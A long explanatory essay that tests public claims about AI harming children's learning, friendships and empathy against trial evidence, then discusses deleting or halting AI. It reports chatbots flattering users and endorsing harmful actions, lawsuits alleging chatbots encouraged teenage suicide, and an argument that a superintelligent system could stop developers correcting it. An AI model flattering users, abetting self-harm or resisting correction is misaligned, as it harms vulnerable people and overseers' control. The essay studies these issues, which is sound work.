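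During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with only their books, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base pupils scored 17% lower than the pupils with books, and the GPT Tutor pupils scored about the same as them. If the pupils with books had averaged 40 marks out of 100 both times, the GPT Base pupils would have gone from 59 in practice to 33 in the exam, and the GPT Tutor pupils from 91 to about 40.

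The chat logs explain most of this. The great majority of the GPT Base pupils asked for the answer and copied it down, so they got little practice. They also copied a lot of mistakes, because the chatbot was right only 51% of the time. Pupils with GPT Tutor couldn't get the answer by asking, and more of them tried the problems themselves.

GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in giving hints and in having the right answers, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the harm came from copying itself and how much from errors in the copied answers. The distinction matters when applying the result to 2026, because current models rarely get school maths wrong. That removes one source of harm, but a chatbot that is nearly always right is also more tempting to copy from.

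Pupils with GPT Base wrongly thought they had learned as much as everyone else, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done much better in the exam. Even high achievers were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own magazine. METR's programmers similarly overestimated their speed with AI. Homework marks and pupils' enthusiasm are therefore poor evidence that AI is helping.

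This study is good evidence for Wierzycka's worry about homework, since a child using ChatGPT at home is in a similar position to the GPT Base group. It doesn't support "You do not learn" taken literally, because those pupils still learned something. It also gives little support to Sidley, as even the carefully restricted chatbot produced no gain in the exam. But the study covered one school and four lessons, and pupils took the exam straight after the practice.

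### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

Anthropic ran a similar trial on adults, though it sells Claude to programmers and so had a commercial reason to hope for a different result. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers to write two small programs using Trio, a collection of ready-made code that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

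The engineers who had worked by hand averaged 67%, and those who had used AI averaged 50%. The AI users had finished only about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The engineers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to find errors.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they worked. The paper and Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) both report the results. Four engineers who handed the whole task to the assistant averaged 39% on the quiz. Four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%, and they were the slowest of all. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, and took just two and a half minutes longer than those who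 handed over the whole task. Two let the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood, and they averaged 86%.

Twelve of the AI users worked in ways that kept them thinking, and they averaged about 69% on the quiz, slightly above the engineers with no AI. The other twelve whom the researchers could classify averaged about 33%. But these groups are tiny, and the engineers chose how to work, so people who ask good questions might have done well anyway. A logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), has the same weakness. Its participants asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once they no longer had it.

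An ordinary chatbot can also improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 students at Middlebury College in Vermont 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Only a randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. On a test immediately afterwards, without AI, that group scored 0.25 standard deviations higher than the rest.

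A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread around the average, and education researchers use it to compare results from different tests. A gain of 0.25 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of a large class to ahead of about 60% of it. At Middlebury, that gain meant about six more questions right in every hundred. The advantage had not faded a week later, when it was 0.27 on a longer test.

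These students mostly used the chatbot to understand the topic. In the group with access, 44% had it explain difficult ideas and only 16% had it draft text. They spent less time writing than the other group and more time reading and looking things up. They also broke the test's ban on AI more often, which may have inflated their scores somewhat. Contractor and Reyes warn that the same students could well use AI to avoid effort on other assignments, and that the overall effect on their education could still be negative.

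### Extra English in Benin City

Sidley was talking about schools, and the most encouraging school trial took place in Nigeria. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a World Bank programme at nine state schools in Benin City in June and July 2024. Pupils aged about 15 went to the computer lab after school twice a week for six weeks. They worked on English in pairs, using a free Microsoft chatbot that ran on GPT-4. A teacher started each session with a prepared prompt telling the chatbot to act as a tutor, then walked around to keep the pairs on task. Power cuts and internet failures were common.

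At the end, pupils in the programme scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those outside it. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in the school's own English exam, which covered far more than the sessions did. The median gain from education programmes tested in this way in poorer countries is about 0.10. The World Bank team equates its result with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. That figure is so large partly because pupils there learn so little in an ordinary year.

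The comparison group had only their normal lessons, while the chatbot group was also offered 18 hours of supervised English. The trial therefore shows that 18 extra hours of English with a chatbot and a teacher in the room are better than no extra English. It did not test whether a teacher with textbooks would have done just as well in the same time. But many African countries are short of teachers, so for most of these pupils the realistic alternative to the chatbot was no extra English.

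Only 64% of the pupils assigned to the programme and 50% of the others took the final test, which could distort the comparison if the keener pupils stayed. The researchers' statistical checks for this still showed a positive effect. But leaving out one large school reduces the gain on the overall test, which also covered computers and AI, from 0.31 to about 0.16. Pupils who already had better marks or came from better-off homes gained more.

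Even so, this trial is probably more relevant to South Africa than any study from an American college. In an international reading test in 2021, 81% of South African Grade 4 pupils could not read for meaning. Cheap extra help would be worth having there even if a good teacher would do better.

### Chatbots that lecturers designed

The largest and best trial of 2026 came out in November, and Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, two of the Turkish experiment's authors, worked on it. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 classes over three terms, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Each lecturer designed AI tools to suit their own class, with technical help from the research team.

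The researchers randomly chose which classes would start using AI immediately and which would wait a term. They then compared exam scores in both groups with those from earlier years. If scores rose by five points in the classes with AI and by two in the waiting classes, the estimated effect of AI would be three points. Nearly all the exams were on paper in a supervised room, and none allowed AI.

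Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when every student is weighted equally, or 0.26 when every class is. The uncertainty is large because it depends on the number of classes, and the data are consistent with a student-level rise of anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59. Attendance, homework and students' ratings of the course did not measurably change.

In 19 classes, the lecturers built coaching programs that asked students questions, and in 18 they built tutors for practice and exam preparation. Other lecturers had students interview simulated clients or managers. Most of the lecturers required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer. This didn't always work. One lecturer rewrote the chatbot's instructions several times, but it still kept giving answers away.

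A lecturer who has spent weeks redesigning a course may teach it better for reasons unrelated to AI, and the trial can't rule that out. Students in the waiting classes could presumably use ChatGPT on their own. If so, the trial compares AI use planned by a lecturer with students using AI as they please, which is useful but doesn't show how AI compares with no AI. The students were also adults at university, who may need less protection from shortcuts than a child of ten.

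Other trials also suggest that AI can tutor competently. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly gave people preparing for the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate school, a human tutor, an AI tutor or no tutor. It found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring. Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* describes a 2025 review of 28 school studies with nearly 5,000 pupils. AI tutoring programs generally helped, but they had almost no advantage over simpler software that also made pupils work actively. Good exercises and quick feedback seem to account for most of the benefit.

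### Does AI make people "stupider"?

People who share Wierzycka's view often point to a 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. Fifty-four adults from universities around Boston wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

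The result is striking but not very surprising, because people remember little of what they did not write, and a brain works less hard when a machine does part of the job. Kosmyna and colleagues did not measure intelligence, and they asked journalists not to say that AI makes people "stupid" or "dumb".

To show a lasting effect, the team needed to show that ChatGPT users did worse later without it. They tested this in a fourth session some months after the first, but only 18 people came back. Nine of them had used ChatGPT before and now wrote unaided, and their brain activity was weaker than that of the people who had written unaided from the start. Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone, two education researchers in Australia, pointed out that the group that had always written unaided had by then practised it three times, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time. Practice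 alone could explain the difference. Other critics have questioned how the team analysed the brain recordings.

Surveys aren't much help either. Shen and Tamkin note that people who use AI a lot tend to score worse on critical thinking, but this may be because people who dislike thinking hard use AI more.

The best evidence for Wierzycka's other claim, that people "forget how to process problems", comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics who check the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. After some months of using AI regularly, they found one in only 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. This was not a randomized trial, so changes in the patients or the workload might explain the drop. But if AI was the cause, then within months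 experienced professionals lost some of a valuable skill they had stopped exercising. That would not mean they had become less intelligent in general.

### The schools Sidley had in mind

Six months before the radio interview, Sidley wrote a column about AI schools in the Daily Friend (2025), and he probably had its examples in mind on the air. The main one was Alpha School, an American chain of private schools where children spend two hours a day learning academic subjects from software and the rest of the day on projects and life skills. He also mentioned David Game College in London, whose pilot had 16 pupils, and a school district in Putnam County, Tennessee, where 1,200 pupils took a computer science course through an AI platform and all passed. His last example, an Indian app called AcademIQ, mainly saves teachers time planning lessons.

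He was more careful in the column than on air. He wrote that Alpha reported its own figures, that its fees would skew the results, and that it was too early to judge the London pilot. The Tennessee pass rate means little without knowing how hard the course was. But the district was very short of computer science teachers, and many of those pupils might otherwise have had no course.

Alpha School, which charges up to $75,000 a year, promises that pupils will learn twice as fast as their peers. Its schools employ "guides" who motivate children but don't plan lessons or mark homework. Alpha publishes chatbot-written analyses of its test results, including one that calls them "extraordinary by any national benchmark". Scientific American reports that it has not released the underlying data. Andrew McEachin, who helped to develop the test Alpha uses, told the magazine that high scores may reflect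 which children attend the school more than what it does for them. Children whose parents can pay such fees would mostly do well anywhere.

Alpha's internal figures are less flattering. Only 42% of its pupils met the target of learning twice as fast in both maths and reading, according to Arshad (2026), in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day*. The target is ambitious, and a school that really doubled the progress of 42% of its children would still be remarkable. But among pupils who started in the lower half nationally in maths, just 37% met the target. Guides and parents also said that some children worked late into the night, which casts doubt on the two-hour day.

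Results from schools that don't charge fees are a better test. *How Texas Helped a Private School Chain's AI Tool Get Into Public* (Churchill, 2026) identified at least two charter schools (state-funded schools under independent management) where pupils using Alpha's program did significantly worse in state tests than Alpha's leaders had projected. At one in Austin, 21% of pupils passed. We can't blame the software for that figure without knowing how those pupils would have done otherwise, but the figure isn't evidence that the program improved their results. More than 2,600 pupils at state schools in Texas and South Carolina now use the program.

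Carl Hendrick, one of Alpha's learning scientists, reasonably argues that comparing software with an excellent teacher is unfair, because most children don't have one now. A randomized trial could fairly easily test whether pupils learn more at Alpha than they would elsewhere. Its schools could admit applicants by lottery and also follow those who lost. But 50CAN, an American education charity, still described independent research as something Alpha might "eventually agree to". Until Alpha agrees, the evidence from Benin City supports Sidley's claim about schools better than the evidence from the schools he seems to have had in mind.

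### When each of them is right

Wierzycka is right about pupils who are unsupervised and can get a chatbot to do their exercises. This is common. Sidley's own column cites a finding that 63% of American high-school pupils use AI in ways they know their school forbids. Sidley is right when a teacher has planned how pupils will use the chatbot, when pupils have to attempt the work before they get help, and when the alternative is little or no teaching. Older students who want to understand a subject can also benefit from an ordinary chatbot. Schools can make AI more likely to help pupils learn by testing them without it, because pupils who expect such a test have less to gain from copying.

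Researchers know very little about effects that last longer than a year. The Turkish pupils took their exam in the same lesson, the Middlebury students came back after a week and the Nigerian programme lasted six weeks. Li and colleagues ran their trial for three terms, but few classes repeated the course with AI, and the researchers did not report how much students remembered later.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) has the longest record. It followed 10,419 people on a programming practice website from 2018 to 2025 and checked which of them reached international contests that ban AI. The results suggest that these contests screen out people who use AI in place of their own practice, but not those who use it alongside practice. This fits the short trials, but the programmers chose how to use AI, and contestants at this level are very unusual learners.

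*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that better evidence is slow to arrive because AI companies can see what millions of people do with their products but not what those people could do unaided, while experiments that measure unaided ability are small and short. The paper does not treat the current evidence as proof that AI is eroding learning at scale. The biggest gap in the evidence concerns young children, because nearly all these trials involved teenagers or adults. A child who started school in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, will not finish until about 2035.

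## Do chatbots replace children's friendships and reduce their empathy?

Wierzycka fears for children's friendships as well as their schooling. In June she gave van Niekerk the example of a child who faces bullies at school and comes home to ChatGPT, which "reinforces everything that you've done". She argued that such a child has less reason to make real friends and so becomes less empathetic.

Wierzycka argues that children use chatbots as friends, that the chatbots tell them what they want to hear, and that the children therefore spend less time with people and become less empathetic. There is strong evidence that chatbots flatter people, but hardly any about how they affect children's empathy.

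### Trying a companion and relying on one

Much of the alarm comes from a figure in Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). The American charity, which campaigns on children and technology, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, and 72% said they had used an AI companion. According to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary for Californian school boards, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% every day.

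Education Week (2025) reported that Michael Robb, the charity's head of research, thought the 72% was so high that some teenagers might have been counting ordinary use of ChatGPT. The survey defined companions as digital friends or characters, but Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) lists ChatGPT among the tools the survey covered, so the confusion would be understandable.

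Most teenagers do not prefer AI companions to real-life friendships, although the World Economic Forum article published before Davos cited the charity's research as showing that teenagers already do. In the 2025 survey, 31% found talking to a companion at least as satisfying as talking to real friends, according to Futurism. Among companion users, 80% spent more time with their real friends and 6% spent more with the AI.

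Surveys that ask what teenagers do with chatbots produce lower figures. The Pew Research Center found in autumn 2025 that 16% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Courthouse News reports that Pew surveyed 1,458 teenagers and that 64% of them used chatbots. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 told the research organisation RAND they had sought help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier.

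The most useful figures on younger children come from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, but only 13% did so every week. The survey also asked all the children whom they would turn to first with such a problem, and 56% chose an adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among children who rated their happiness at 6 out of 10 or lower, 16% chose a chatbot.

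A quarter of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI, or about 8% of all the children surveyed, said it sometimes understood them better than most people do. In another survey from the same charity, only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot", according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

The polling company Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries outside the United States. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and about 93% had at least one strong friendship in person. Since only about 7% lacked such a friendship, most of those who used AI as a companion, at least roughly 26 of every 33, must also have had one.

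Wierzycka told the podcast that AI was now children's "best friend" in many cases. She may be right if "many" means a large number of children, since 5% of Americans aged 9 to 17 is nearly two million. But they are a small minority, and unhappy children are much more likely to be among them.

### Why chatbots flatter

Sycophancy comes largely from training on people's ratings. Developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then use many thousands of these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, which gives any answer a score. In the usual version, the scores a and b of two answers predict how often people will prefer the first:

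P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose answer A agrees with the user, answer B is candid, and people choose A 60% of the time. Then a − b is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.405. The developers now adjust the chatbot to give answers that score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. If the training works perfectly, it multiplies the odds of A over B by

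e^((a − b)/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a common sort of value, the odds rise about 58-fold. A chatbot that used to give each answer half the time would now agree with the user about 98% of the time, although the raters had only a mild preference for agreement.

Real training is messier, and raters also reward accuracy, which discourages flattery. But something similar happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made it praise users so lavishly, even for terrible ideas, that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened another signal that limited flattery. So companies can reduce sycophancy when they want to, though they may lose some of their users' approval.

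### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how much chatbots flatter people and how this affects them. Their paper appeared in *Science* two weeks after Sidley's radio interview. They first gave 11 AI models 11,587 questions and statements. These included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

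On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do in 39% of their answers, and the models' rate was about 48 percentage points higher. The headline figure that AI affirms users "49% more often" than humans seems to be the average of three such gaps, of 48, 51 and 47 points. If so, it is also in percentage points, and the difference is much bigger than it sounds. The tests included GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, and newer models may do better or worse.

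The team then asked 800 adults to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half, chosen at random, got a chatbot adjusted to flatter about as much as commercial ones do, and the rest got a more candid one. Afterwards everyone answered questions on a seven-point scale. Those who had talked to the flattering chatbot were 25% more convinced that they had been right (about one point) and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (about half a point).

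Another 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute and read a single reply. Here the flattering reply had larger effects, raising conviction by 43% to 62% and lowering willingness to make amends by 21% to 28%. Making the tone warmer or telling people that the reply came from a human instead of an AI made no detectable difference. People also rated the flattering replies as better and were keener to use that chatbot again, so training on users' approval will keep pushing companies towards flattery.

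One finding is especially relevant to Wierzycka's point about empathy. In the 2025 preprint of this work, Cheng and colleagues report that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or that person's point of view. If a friend asks "How do you think she felt?" and a chatbot doesn't, the person who confides in the chatbot gets less practice at considering how others feel.

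These are good experiments, but the participants were 38 years old on average and had one conversation each. The researchers measured what people said they would do and didn't check whether they apologised. They also compared a flattering chatbot with a candid one, rather than with a friend. A teenager's friends often take her side too, probably more readily than strangers on Reddit.

Wierzycka's own example also illustrates the problem poorly. A bullied child who hears that the bullying isn't her fault is usually hearing the truth, and may badly need to hear it. The experiments are more relevant to the bully, who could get ChatGPT to agree that the other child deserved it.

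### Do people see less of one another?

Children who use AI more are lonelier. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. A study of 39,761 pupils in Ontario found that those who used chatbots for emotional support or personal advice were more likely to feel isolated, according to the University of Ottawa's website. But lonely children have more reason to talk to a chatbot, so these figures don't show whether AI makes anyone lonelier. The psychologist Anne Maheux told NPR in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that early data suggest both that distressed children seek out AI and that it may then make their distress worse.

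Randomized trials can separate the two. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports the best-known one, which researchers at OpenAI and MIT ran for four weeks with 981 adults. They asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to nine groups. Each group had a different combination of format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and topic (personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked).

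The differences between the groups were small and mixed. Voice chatbots seemed at first to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text chatbots did, but this advantage faded among heavy users. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier at the end than those who could choose their topics, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

News reports focused on the finding that the people who used ChatGPT most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned people a chatbot, but the participants chose how long to spend on it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. There was also no group without a chatbot. The trial therefore can't show whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier than they would have been without it.

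A trial from November 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, was half as long but tested that question much more directly. Researchers randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI for either two weeks or one day. Because both groups gave up AI, participants were less likely to guess the purpose or to drop out of one group more than the other. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely and spent more time with people than the one-day group did. Participants knew what they had given up, so some may have reported what they thought the researchers hoped to hear.

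This is the best evidence for Wierzycka's claim that AI displaces human contact, but the participants mostly used ChatGPT to get things done, not as a friend. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection, and a fifth of the participants had never used AI socially. The researchers suggest that AI can displace human contact even then. Somebody who asks ChatGPT how to fix a tap, for example, doesn't ring her father about it. If that is the cause, a rule against AI companions would not prevent most of the effect.

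Experiments on AI companions themselves are more favourable. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, college students given a companion app designed to support well-being felt better than those who were not.

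The same review describes a less encouraging comparison, in which people texted every day with either a companion chatbot or a randomly chosen human peer. Texting with the human reduced loneliness more. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the pairs of people had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, at Princeton, had adults chat with a companion chatbot for ten minutes a day over three weeks and found no significant effect on their social lives.

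The studies disagree partly because they compare chatbots with different things. Chatbots do better than a video and worse than a person, much as the Nigerian pupils' English chatbot was better than no extra lesson. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in the Chinese city of Guangzhou, fits this pattern. People who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human contacts, but those who had become emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. This single survey can't show cause, and older people have less to lose by staying in than children, who are still learning how to make friends.

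*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by AI were slightly less lonely later, but they were also more anxious about dealing with people, and that anxiety in turn predicted more loneliness.

No trial in this group tested children. It would be hard to get permission for a trial that gave ten-year-olds an AI companion, but easier to justify one that asked children who already had one to give it up. AI might also help some children make friends. In the March survey, 47% of AI users who found it hard to make friends had practised conversations or social skills with AI. That could be useful rehearsal for a shy child, but nobody has shown whether it leads to more real conversations.

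### Measuring empathy

Psychologists distinguish affective empathy, which is being moved by what another person feels, from cognitive empathy, which is working out what that person thinks or feels. A skilled swindler, for example, may read people well but feel little for them. The most widely used test for adults is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which Mark Davis published around 1980. It has 28 statements, and people mark how well each one describes them. Seven measure empathic concern, such as feeling tender towards people who are worse off. Another seven measure perspective-taking, such as trying to imagine how a disagreement looks to a friend. The rest cover getting absorbed in fictional characters and becoming distressed in emergencies.

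People's descriptions of their own empathy can be unreliable because someone with little empathy may not know it. Researchers who study children therefore also ask parents and teachers, or watch what a child does when someone else is upset.

The best long-run test of Wierzycka's remark that empathy is collapsing around the world comes from the American psychologist Sara Konrath, though her data cover only the United States. In 2011 she and her colleagues combined 72 samples of college students, nearly 14,000 people, who had taken Davis's test between 1979 and 2009. Empathic concern fell by about 0.65 standard deviations and perspective-taking by 0.44, with most of the drop after 2000. A fall of 0.65 means the average student at the end of the period would have shown less concern than about three-quarters of students at the start.

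Konrath's team later extended the figures to 2018 and found that both kinds of empathy had been rising since about 2008 and had made up most of the earlier drop. That drop alone would have supported Wierzycka's impression of a decline, but not her explanation, since it came long before chatbots. Empathy recovered during the years in which nearly every American student acquired a smartphone, which doesn't fit the assumption that screens erode it. The figures show no collapse, but they stop four years before ChatGPT and don't cover other countries, so empathy may have fallen since.

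To find out whether chatbots reduce children's empathy, researchers would have to measure chatbot use and empathy over several years. They would also have to account for changes that come with age, since *Rethinking empathy development in childhood and adolescence* reports that empathy tends to increase from late childhood into the teenage years. Suppose a child who uses a chatbot has an empathy score of 50 at age 10 and 55 at age 13. The chatbot has done harm if the score would have reached 60 without it, but has helped if the score would have reached only 53.

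No published study seems to have tracked children's chatbot use and empathy over time. The closest research is mostly one-off surveys on other questions. *Teens, Tech, and Talk*, for instance, asked adolescents how they felt after chatting with Snapchat's built-in chatbot, and it recommends longer studies. The World Economic Forum's article cited no study for its warning about empathy, and Turkle's phrase "pretend empathy" describes what a chatbot offers, not a loss of empathy in its user.

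So Wierzycka was wrong to tell van Niekerk that "you are seeing" a decline in children's empathy now. She may have reported the psychologists accurately, and they may have noticed something real in the children they treat. But therapists mostly meet children who are in trouble, and they can't tell from them what is happening to the rest. The fear is still reasonable, because Cheng and colleagues found that one flattering conversation made adults less willing to make amends, and a child might have thousands. That could weaken empathy even in children who see their friends as often as before.

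### The deaths of teenagers

In the most serious cases relevant to Wierzycka's complaint about mental health, teenagers killed themselves after long, intimate conversations with chatbots.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology. Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots that play characters, and Garcia alleged that one playing a character from *Game of Thrones* had drawn her son into an emotional and sexualised relationship. She also alleged that the company had released a dangerous product to children without proper safeguards. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it, along with cases from families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms.

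The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from telling his family how he felt and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. It said the quoted messages needed more context, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Scientific American reports that several AI companies face legal action over teenagers' use of chatbots.

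The Character.AI cases ended in settlements in January 2026, before any court had found that a chatbot caused a teenager's death. A settlement isn't an admission or a finding of fault. The chat records show that vulnerable children told chatbots about suicidal thoughts and that the chatbots sometimes answered very badly. They can't show what would have happened without the chatbots, because suicide usually has several causes and some of these teenagers were already struggling. A handful of cases also can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate among the millions of teenagers who use them. Some of those teenagers may have found help because a chatbot told them where to look.

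Even without proof about the overall rate, a product for children should respond properly to a child in danger. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 61% of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI said that a chatbot had never told them where to get mental health support. Many of them may not have needed that information, but among those who were often or sometimes lonely, about half had never received it either.

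Robb notes in a presentation on AI companions that Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025, after the lawsuits. Many teenagers therefore lost their companions at about the same time and not by choice. Any researcher who had already asked them about their friends and loneliness could learn a good deal by asking again.

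## Could AI be deleted, and what could regulation do?

Wierzycka wanted someone to press delete "or regulate against it", and added that AI "cannot be allowed and cannot be deployed". Those are three separate demands. Deleting AI would mean destroying existing systems. A ban on deployment would let companies keep their systems but not offer them to the public. Regulation would let people keep using AI under certain conditions.

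### What a delete button would have to reach

A trained model is a set of files that hold its parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. If one company has the only copies, deleting them is easy, and regulators have occasionally ordered it. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms it had built with data collected illegally from children on a diet app. In principle the same could happen to the main models behind ChatGPT and Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't give out the files.

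Many other developers let people download their models. Meta said in March 2025 that its Llama models had been downloaded more than a billion times, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also give away powerful models. The copies are on laptops, university servers and company networks worldwide, and nobody has a list of them. If there were a million copies of a model and the police found 99.99% of them, the 100 they missed would be enough to replace the rest. Even a restricted release can leak. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the files on a public file-sharing network.

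The files are useless without chips to run them, so governments could target the chips instead. Production of new chips would be the easiest to stop. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest details. But the chips already in use will last for years, and smaller models run on an ordinary gaming computer. Confiscating everything that can run AI would also take away equipment used for film effects and weather forecasts.

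The methods for training models would survive too. OpenAI held back the full version of its model GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, who used to work there, trained an equivalent model in 24 hours on $672 of rented computing and published the instructions. Keeping AI deleted would therefore also require a permanent worldwide ban on training new models.

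No single actor could do all this. The American government could shut down American companies, but it has no authority over a hard drive in Hangzhou or Johannesburg. The major powers would have to act together for decades against millions of people who didn't want to give up their copies. They would also lose AlphaFold and the Swedish mammogram software unless they made exceptions, which would mean not deleting "the whole lot".

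### Halting only the most advanced AI

Most campaigners who want to stop AI are trying to stop systems that nobody has built yet. Tegmark worked on the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Its signatories include Bengio and, as Tegmark told the Davos town hall on ethics, Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

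Such a ban would do nothing for the children Wierzycka worries about, because they could go on using every existing AI companion.

The case for a halt is that several companies openly aim to build superintelligence, but nobody knows how to make sure it would do what people want. If it didn't, people might not get a second attempt, because a system that can outwit its developers could also stop them from correcting it. No company can safely wait on its own, since its competitors would carry on. In March 2023, the same institute asked developers in a letter to pause their largest projects for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major developer paused. The newer statement therefore calls for a prohibition, which only governments can impose.

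Public opinion seems to favour delay. Tegmark told the town hall that 95% of Americans don't want an unregulated race, according to Digital Watch's transcript. He was probably referring to his institute's survey of 2,000 adults, in which 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Some of the other 95% were unsure rather than opposed, but 64% of respondents said that superintelligence should wait until it is proven safe or should never be built.

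Critics object that nobody could enforce a halt. A government can't ban "superintelligence" without deciding which projects count, and even developers don't know exactly what a model will be able to do before they train it. The usual proposal is to limit the computing used in training, which can at least be measured. But developers keep finding more efficient methods, and researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, a limit would have to fall to an eighth of its original level within two years just to block models of the same ability, and later estimates put the pace even higher.

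Supporters reply that the largest projects are hard to hide, since they need tens of thousands of chips from a very short supply chain and as much electricity as a city. Digital Watch reported that Bengio told a Davos roundtable that even rivals have a common interest in preventing AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that he compared this with Cold War cooperation on nuclear risks. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because an inspector who finds highly enriched uranium has a fairly good idea of what it could be for, while a hall full of AI chips looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering users' questions. An agreement would probably need monitoring inside the data centres, which neither the United States nor China has agreed to.

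The other main objection is that a halt would cost lives by delaying medicines. Suppose that it put off a cure for all cancers by one year. At about ten million deaths a year, that would be a terrible price. But there are roughly 8.2 billion people, and

10 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.0012

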